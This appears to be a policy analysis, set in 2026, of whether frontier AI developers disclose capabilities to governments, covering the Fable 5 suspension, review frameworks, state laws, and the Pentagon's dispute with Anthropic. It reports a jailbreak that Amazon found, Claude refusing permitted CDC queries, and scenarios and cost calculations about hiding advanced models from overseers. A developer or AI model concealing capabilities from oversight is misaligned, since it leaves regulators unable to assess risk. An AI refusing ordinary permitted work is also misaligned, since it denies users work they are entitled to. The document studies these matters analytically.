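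The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to avoid the order. A senior White House official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* called the controls a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no explanation beyond a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials spent the morning asking for a voluntary withdrawal without making clear what would happen if Anthropic refused.

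### Did Anthropic's own disclosures play a part?

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of its plan to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that nobody objected. Government testers had also helped to attack the model's safeguards before the launch. The advance notice didn't prevent the suspension, though it doesn't seem to have caused it.

Another disclosure did more harm. In the spring Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that this damaged trust in Anthropic among national security officials, and that the National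 Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials were presumably upset both by the expansion and by hearing of it only afterwards. If Anthropic had kept the list to itself, it might have avoided trouble for a while but been in much worse trouble once someone noticed.

Anthropic's public statements probably mattered too. It had said repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking to release to the general public. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. So the government acted only against the company whose model had already alarmed officials, even though the jailbreak exposed nothing beyond the reach of older models. A developer that had described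 the same model as a routine improvement might have faced a milder response than an export order.

This is hard to separate from politics. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its models, and some of the president's advisers disliked the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it fixed the flaw. A weakness that another company found in a product already on sale triggered the suspension, though Anthropic's disclosures probably made officials quicker to act.

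Amazon could test Fable 5 only because Anthropic had released it. If Anthropic had kept the model internal, no outside company could have found the jailbreak, which gives other developers a reason to keep their own models internal. But if officials found out about an internal model anyway, the same export rules could stop the developer's foreign employees from using it for research.

### How it ended

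Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first round of talks ended with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks forbidden requests. It says the classifier stops Amazon's reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic came out of the suspension committed to telling officials more than before. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable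 5 AI model* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, in a letter seen by Bloomberg, that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

The suspension also affected OpenAI, which was about to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model only to partners that the administration had approved. The company said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Official alarm about one developer's model can thus lead to limits on a competitor's release, however much or little the competitor has disclosed about its own model.

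A court might not have upheld the order. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress never designed export powers for software that people use over the internet. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. But a lawsuit takes months, and Anthropic needed its models back within weeks. A developer therefore has to consider what officials can do before a court rules, as well as what a judge would eventually allow.

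### The voluntary review framework

On 2 June, ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order that took a much gentler approach. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or clearance for new models. The order invites developers to let the government examine their most capable systems before release.

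Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the NSA, after consulting other agencies, sets a classified threshold for what counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer with such a model can give agencies access for up to 30 days before any wider release. The agencies also help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and an even earlier one would have made the vetting mandatory.

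Developers have reason to doubt how voluntary the review is. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order, whatever its form, sets up a substantial system for reviewing models. One person familiar with the June suspension told Axios that it had created a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer dare to cross the White House. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies they were in conflict with. A developer can decline the review, but it may then fear that its model will be treated as Fable 5 was.

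The administration finalised the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and presented it to leading companies at the White House on 4 August. It didn't publish the text, so outsiders rely on accounts from people who attended or heard about the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't publish) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Officials also reportedly told companies to submit models nearly ready to launch rather than early versions.

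This last detail limits what the government learns. If a developer has a system for three to nine months before release, as Kokotajlo guessed, officials would learn about it from a 30-day review only near the end of that time. They would learn nothing from the framework about a model its developer never planned to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

The framework reportedly also limits who can use a model during the review. Nolan writes that the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and she quotes an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models". She takes this to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model while officials examine it. The phrase could also refer only to the copy under review, so that staff could keep using another copy.

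If Nolan's reading is right, a company whose best model helps build the next one would lose up to a month of that help by submitting it, while a company that used its model only to answer customers' questions would lose much less. The rule would also give developers a reason to finish as much internal work as possible before telling officials that a model was ready, or to never release their best research model.

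The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to release it. Keeping a hacking benchmark secret has some justification, since a published test would help developers train models to pass it or to hide their abilities from it. Secrecy is harder to justify for rules on how long a review lasts and who may attend.

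### The September accord and Clayton's task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*.

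An outside auditor could make concealment harder, but only if the auditor sees internal models and can tell the government about them. An auditor who reports only to the board would mostly tell the company what it already knows. Clayton is also an intelligence chief, and a developer may find it easier to share secrets with him than with a civilian regulator, because his staff are used to keeping them. But the developer may also worry more about what the government will do with the information. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it.

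### What the law requires

The federal arrangements are voluntary, but some developers also have legal duties to report. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice explains how to meet them.

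The main differences appear below. The duties come from Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which compares the laws as of January 2026. The fines come from the laws themselves.

| Law | What developers must report | When | Models used only internally | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use; safety incidents | Quarterly; incidents within 15 days | Covered, but important terms are undefined | $1 million per violation |
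| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, plus registration as a developer | Quarterly; incidents within 72 hours | Covered, but important terms are undefined | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act (EU) | Detailed model reports; serious incidents | Report when the model goes on the market; incidents at any stage | Apparently covered, except for models solely for scientific research | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

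All three laws cover internal models to some degree, but both state laws depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", and neither defines the word. A developer could have a few dozen researchers working with its most capable model all day and argue that this wasn't extensive use. In Europe, the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly get the company's general safety framework, which describes its procedures rather than what the model can do.

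Quarterly reporting also leaves gaps. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If summaries are due every 91 days and staff get the model at a random point between them, there is a 54% chance that no summary is due during those 42 days. Kwon and Casper add that companies can keep changing an internal model between summaries, and that neither state law defines which changes require a new one. The summaries don't include the underlying test results, so officials can't check them.

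Officials also have to know what to ask about, which is hard when they can't observe an internal model. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site. They describe the problem as circular, because regulators need information to use their powers and need those powers to get it. California's law partly addresses this by protecting certain employees who report dangers. New York's law lacks such protection but requires developers to register, so the state learns who they are but not what systems they have.

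The state laws therefore require a developer to reveal fairly little, and mostly in confidence. They also give state officials no general power to stop a release. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The US government showed in June that it would use export controls for much the same purpose.

### Comparing fines with delay

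How much could Anthropic have lost from the suspension? La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5 suspendus* (2026) gives its annual revenue, at the rate it was then earning, as $47 billion. That is about $129 million a day, so 18 days of sales come to:

$47 billion × 18/365 ≈ $2.3 billion

This is an upper limit, since it assumes that all of Anthropic's sales stopped. The true loss was probably far smaller, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so the $47 billion came almost entirely from older products. But losing even 1% of sales would have cost $23 million, much more than a state fine.

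| Cost | Amount | Time Anthropic would take to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum SB 53 fine, or first RAISE fine | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| Later RAISE fine | $3 million | 34 minutes |
| 18-day suspension, 1% of sales lost | $23 million | 4 hours |
| Maximum EU fine, at 3% of $47 billion | $1.4 billion | 11 days |
| 18-day suspension, all sales lost | $2.3 billion | 18 days |

The EU figure is also an overestimate for a company growing this fast, because the Commission would base the fine on the previous year's turnover. Still, it is the only fine in the table big enough to matter to a large developer. New York would have to fine Anthropic for more than 770 violations to match the upper limit on the company's losses from the suspension.

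Delay is expensive even without a suspension. Suppose a new model would add 10% to a company's annual sales of $47 billion. Delaying its release by 30 days would cost up to $390 million in sales, and the 90 days in the earlier draft of the order would cost nearly $1.2 billion. A developer could reduce the loss by preparing for the launch during the review, which may be one reason companies wanted the shorter period. Some customers would also buy later, unless they had already bought from a competitor.

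These figures suggest that fines alone can't get a developer to disclose. Suppose a suspension would cost it $23 million, and the fine for not telling officials about a model is $1 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, saying nothing would be cheaper as long as it believed that disclosure carried more than about a 4% chance of suspension.

### What the fines leave out

The legal risk of hiding something from the government depends on how a developer does it. Under section 1001 of the US criminal code, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. This applies to individual executives, and the threat of prison may deter them more than a fine would deter the company. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Silence is usually safer,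 unless the law requires the company to disclose. A cautious executive therefore has a much stronger legal reason to avoid lying than to volunteer information.

Lawsuits could also be expensive, since investors can sue a company that misled them about something important. The risk grows when the company sells shares to the public. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing shortly before the suspension, at a valuation of $965 billion. A 1% fall in that valuation would cost its shareholders $9.65 billion, about four times the upper limit on its lost sales. But protecting a company's valuation can also be a reason for silence, because news that the government may suspend its best model could lower its value too.

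The other large risk of hiding progress is losing officials' trust. Officials who have caught a developer hiding something will presumably check its next claims more harshly. Even when Anthropic itself told officials about the 50 extra organisations, the news seems to have made some of them readier to use emergency powers, and they would hardly have been more forgiving if they had heard it from someone else.

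A rough calculation shows how large these other costs must be to make concealment more expensive than disclosure. Suppose disclosure carries a 10% chance of a suspension, and officials have a 50% chance of discovering concealment. These probabilities are invented, and nobody outside a developer knows what numbers its executives would use. If a suspension would cost $23 million, the expected cost of disclosure is $2.3 million, and concealment is more expensive if discovery would cost the company more than $4.6 million in total. Legal fees alone might exceed that. If a suspension would cost the full $2.3 billion, that threshold rises to $460 million. A company that expects only minor disruption therefore has good reason to be open, but one that expects to lose its main product may not.

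### When telling regulators pays

Disclosure can also benefit a developer by giving it influence over the rules. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, says he was referring to its executives' disclosures of safety concerns. Regulatory capture is when an industry or company gets regulators to serve its interests. On this theory, a large developer warns officials about its own systems so they will write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

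Anthropic did gain influence after announcing Mythos Preview. By its own account, it worked closely with several parts of the US government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the June order. While settling the suspension, it also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft an industry standard for judging jailbreaks. The draft would score each jailbreak on how much new capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first score is low if other models can already do the same thing. Amazon's discovery would therefore probably have counted as minor under Anthropic's proposed standard, if its tests were right.

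The federal framework may favour large companies as well. Stan argues that they have an advantage because they have read rules that others haven't, and a company that knows what testers look for can prepare. The framework's effect on developers who publish their models' weights is less clear. Nolan reports that it seems to leave them out, which spares them a review but may lead cautious customers to prefer models the government has examined.

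Sacks's accusation fits the events of 2026 less well. Anthropic, which had talked most about the dangers of its models, lost the use of them, while its competitors could go on selling theirs. The strictest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law does little to burden small competitors. Anthropic also asks for rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would help it against rivals that spend less on safety, but they would bind it too. A company can want regulation because it believes AI is dangerous and still prefer the rules that suit it best.

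Developers can also gain by telling regulators about another company's model. Amazon sells its own AI models as well as Anthropic's, and some of its staff joked that the company had "snitched". Jassy may simply have been worried, since he reportedly told Bessent that every frontier developer's models concerned him. His call reached the Treasury Secretary before Anthropic could give its side. Once customers, partners or investors have access to a model, its developer can't count on officials staying uninformed, and may do better to tell them first.

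## What the military can offer a developer or take from it

Regulators who worry about a powerful model usually want fewer people to use it, but defence officials may want to use it themselves, without the developer's restrictions and before any other country has something similar. A developer that is ahead therefore has something valuable to sell to the military, but the military may also try to take it.

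### Legal powers and their limits

The US government's most direct way to compel a developer is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make a company fill defence orders before any others. For an AI developer, that could mean serving the military first when chips are short. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale, though the department can override a refusal. Officials could therefore probably demand more use of a model that a company already sells, but it is much less clear that they could make the company train a new model or drop its usual restrictions.

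The Act also lets the president demand information, which matters more for uncovering hidden progress. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report very large training runs and their safety test results. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a later president could issue a similar one. Officials could put the same questions to every developer, so they wouldn't need to know which one had a powerful unreleased model. Critics argued that Biden had gone beyond the purpose of a law meant for industrial supplies, and the courts never settled the question.

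A supply-chain-risk designation bars a company's products from military supply chains. Two laws allow it. One, known as section 3252, covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), has broader wording. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the limits of section 3252. The defence secretary must consult procurement officials, conclude in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and notify Congress. He can't order defence contractors to stop all business with the company. A designation also can't force a developer to hand anything over, and it would have little effect on one with no defence customers.

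Officials generally can't classify a company's own research. The presidential order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. (Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the law treats it as secret whoever produces it.) But if a developer builds a special model under a defence contract, that work can be classified. Its staff could then go to prison for describing the work to outsiders, and the company would have a lawful reason not to tell the public about it.

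The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions that companies make for themselves, but only if they apply for a patent. Defence agencies can inspect patent applications. If they think publication would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, officials can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. AI developers can avoid such orders by protecting their training methods as trade secrets, which many prefer anyway. The Act may encourage secrecy, since a developer that fears an order has a reason not to describe its method to the Patent Office.

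The government could also nationalise a developer, wholly or in part. The president would probably need authority from Congress, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 after President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Constitution also requires fair compensation. Anthropic was valued at almost $2 trillion when it joined the stock market in November 2026, according to a CNBC interview relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is more than the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. The government would get the chips and the model's weights, but it couldn't make the researchers stay. A partial stake, like the tenth of the chipmaker Intel that the government agreed to take in August 2025, would cost less and give officials influence, and perhaps information, but not control.

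### From contract to ultimatum

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The two had worked together well until a few months earlier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help the Pentagon adopt AI.

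Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its civilian ones and allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence. They forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control such weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data on Americans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary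 Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

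Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, but the talks went on. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reports in the New York Times and the Atlantic, says the Pentagon agreed late in the talks to remove phrases such as "as appropriate", which would have let it reinterpret its promises later. It still wanted to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use its models on classified material collected under surveillance law in return for a binding promise that commercial data would be off limits, but the Pentagon refused.

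At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. Both gave the military up to six months to switch to other suppliers. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under both laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

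### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in Washington, D.C., because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Must the supplier pose a malicious threat? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its public criticism? | Yes | No, they acted because contract talks had failed |
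| Decision | Struck down the designation, 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already suspended the government's measures in March. In August she also ruled against Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to Claude once the military had installed it, the government argued more narrowly that a future version might contain sabotage. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. She also pointed to Michael's friendly email, which was hard to reconcile with the memo he had written two days earlier calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

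The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case, citing the war with Iran. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

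Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like section 3252, required malice. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for choosing another supplier. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor with a say over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Commanders can't rely on software that may not carry out an order. But this is a better reason for ending a contract than for the designation, and even Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

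The FASCSA designation was still in force in late November 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that some government contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products, and stop using them on military work if the Pentagon tells them to. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

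### The price of being useful

The dispute was over terms of use, not hidden capability. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". His March memo mentioned hidden biases and backdoors, but that was a fear about how Claude might behave, not a claim that Anthropic was keeping a better model from the Pentagon. Anthropic was fairly open with officials. Only weeks after the designation, it briefed several agencies on Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access.

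Even so, the case gives other developers some reason to be wary of showing the military what they have. Anthropic was the only company whose models ran on classified systems during the Pentagon's pilot programme, so it had more to lose when the terms changed. A developer that wants to forbid certain military uses can do so most easily before officials depend on its model or know how good it is. It could do that openly by declining to sell to the military, but it would be concealing progress if it hid a capability from the armed forces because they would demand it.

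Anthropic's usefulness also gave it some protection. The CIA, which used Claude, privately pressed for a settlement, according to The Decoder. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, and by April officials were discussing how to use Mythos. But Anthropic's usefulness did not prevent the designation, partly because Hegseth could turn to other vendors. A developer far ahead of its rivals would be harder to replace and so harder to blacklist, but it would also be a more tempting target for the Defense Production Act.

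After seeing how officials and judges treated Anthropic's candour, a cautious executive might conclude that it is safer to discuss a model's limits in private, or to leave the military to discover them. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a weakness that a buyer should want to hear about. Anthropic had also suggested that the Pentagon could call it to ask for exceptions to its limits, and Michael described this in a memo as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's doubts about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy as evidence of risk.

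According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials warned in a brief supporting Anthropic that developers would avoid building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. That may overstate the danger, since OpenAI kept some safeguards and still got an agreement.

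### OpenAI's agreement

Sam Altman called Michael on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, and they had a rough framework within a day. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept the right to build in its own technical safeguards. Altman settled the last details at about 10 p.m. on 27 February, less than five hours after the designation. Earlier that week he had said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to allow its models in autonomous weapons.

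OpenAI says its agreement rules out autonomous weapons because its models run only in the cloud, and such a weapon would need a model on board. Anthropic had considered the same arrangement but rejected it because a drone can connect to a distant data centre. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, criticised OpenAI's promise that its technology wouldn't "direct" autonomous weapons. She thinks this could still allow a model to be part of such a weapon if something else made the final decision. She also criticised Anthropic, and said that no leading AI company had a coherent policy on military use.

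Contract records have since raised doubts about what the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that The Intercept, a news site, obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One is an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, which was also worth up to $200 million. The expanded version includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", or one that seldom turns down an instruction. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the expanded contract that day.

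OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract contained the phrase. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

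The records show that the Pentagon asked for such a model, and OpenAI's own account confirms this. It is still unclear whether OpenAI agreed, and the government lawyer's reversal is a reason to doubt both versions until somebody produces the signed text. The case also shows how little outsiders can learn about military AI contracts, since The Intercept had to sue for the documents and the page with the disputed clause was heavily redacted.

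### Revenue, security and political cover

Contract revenue is probably not the main attraction for the largest developers. A contract worth up to $200 million over two years brings in at most $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of the $47 billion that Anthropic was earning annually by June 2026. The indirect effects are larger. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the contract could pay in a year. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but over a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the measures. For a company of this size, good relations with the Pentagon may be worth more for keeping other customers than for the Pentagon's own payments.

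The government can also help a developer protect its models from theft, particularly by foreign intelligence services. It can vet staff and share warnings that private security firms don't have. In return, the developer has to tell more officials what it is protecting, which adds to the risk of leaks.

Political cover is harder to value. Hegseth shared Altman's announcement from his personal account on the day he blacklisted Anthropic, so OpenAI clearly gained some goodwill. But in June, officials still asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the trouble over Anthropic's Fable 5.

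### Would a secretive developer tell the White House?

Political cover would matter most to a developer with something to hide. This is why Kokotajlo, in an essay for the AI Futures Project, expects the leaders of a secret AGI project to tell the president early, so that the president sees any later whistleblower as a traitor. They would say that the technology is dangerous and must not reach China, and ask for help with security. He argues that even leaders who cared only about their own power would do this.

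He adds several reasons this might work. The White House could help prevent leaks and discredit any that occurred. He doubts that any other part of the government could shut the project down without the president's approval. The president also couldn't judge the developer's safety claims himself, and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each might leak. The law on classification strengthens the argument, because an employee who reveals a company secret mainly risks dismissal and a lawsuit, but would risk prison if the project became classified government work.

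A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose 50 people know about the project and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Telling 20 officials raises it to about 50%, so bringing in the White House makes a leak more likely but less harmful. Suppose an uninformed president would certainly shut the project down after a leak, while an informed one would do so only one time in ten. If t is the chance that an informed president takes control of the project straight away, and the developer thinks this is as bad as a shutdown, telling him is better when:

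t + (1 − t) × 0.5 × 0.1 < 0.4, so t < 0.37

These numbers are invented, but they show that Kokotajlo's conclusion holds only if t is fairly low. Events in 2026 suggest that it might not be. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply a model much less powerful than AGI. In June the government restricted Fable 5 even though Anthropic had told officials about the release in advance. Both models were already in use outside the company, so neither case directly tests Kokotajlo's scenario, but they make it harder to assume that an informed president would be an ally.

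The value of t would also differ between companies. Altman had courted the Trump administration, whereas Trump had prepared his post attacking Anthropic before the final talks were over. A developer on bad terms with the president might prefer to wait for the next president. A developer that told the president probably could not keep the secret from the Pentagon for long, since the president commands the armed forces and would presumably want them to have the system. Kokotajlo's prediction therefore seems most plausible for a developer that already has the president's trust and is willing to let the military use its system.

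### The Manhattan Project and Congress

Kokotajlo's historical parallel is partly right. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Roosevelt paid for the early work from funds he controlled, and the War Department later hid the cost in larger army budgets. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did.

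A few members of Congress did know about the bomb, though. In February 1944 Stimson, the army chief of staff George Marshall and the science adviser Vannevar Bush told three leaders of the House of Representatives, and several senators learned of it that June. These legislators then helped to get the money through without open debate. Telling the few members who could protect the project's funding helped its leaders keep the secret from the rest of Congress. Kokotajlo expects a developer to do something similar with the White House.

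The main purpose of the secrecy was to keep the work from enemies, but officials also worried about Congress. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed it would face relentless investigation and criticism. His concern was blame after the war, which is slightly different from Kokotajlo's claim that the project's leaders feared losing their funding.

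The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on the decision whether to tell the government. Roosevelt had authorised the project, so its leaders never faced that decision. Companies such as DuPont, which built and ran the plant in Washington State, joined because the army asked them to. An AI developer would be a private company with its own money, deciding whether to reveal work that the government hadn't ordered and might want to stop.

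The Manhattan Project also went through a change of president. Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after succeeding Roosevelt, and chose to continue the project. A developer that relied on one president's protection would have to hope that the next president continued it.

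## How competition between developers changes what they reveal

News of a breakthrough can persuade a developer's rivals that they will never catch up. It can also show them that something they had doubted is possible, and give them a reason to spend more on it. Developers therefore have competitive reasons both to boast and to keep quiet, which affects how much governments that rely on public statements learn.

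### When a breakthrough is worth announcing

Economists have modelled research races since about 1980, usually with patents in mind. They often find that competition is fiercest when firms are close together, and that a firm far behind may give up. A developer with a large lead might therefore announce it to discourage the others, while one with a small lead might keep it quiet. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, list other reasons for announcing partial results: to show that the firm is strong and committed to the race, to frighten off competitors who dislike risk, or to stop anyone else from patenting the idea.

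Their own model is about the opposite danger, that an announcement helps competitors. Two firms are trying to solve a first stage of research that may be impossible, and each needs the solution before it can work on the final product. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution, which earns it a reward but lets its rival start on the product too. Or it can hide the solution and work on the product alone, at the risk that the rival also solves the first stage and claims half the reward.

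Song and Zhao find a single symmetric equilibrium, a strategy that both firms follow and neither gains by abandoning. Each firm discloses an early success, hides a later one, and quits if it has had no success by a certain date. Early in the race, the rival won't quit for a long time, so the successful firm takes the sure reward for disclosing. Later, the firm hides its success because the rival is close to quitting and the news would keep it in the race.

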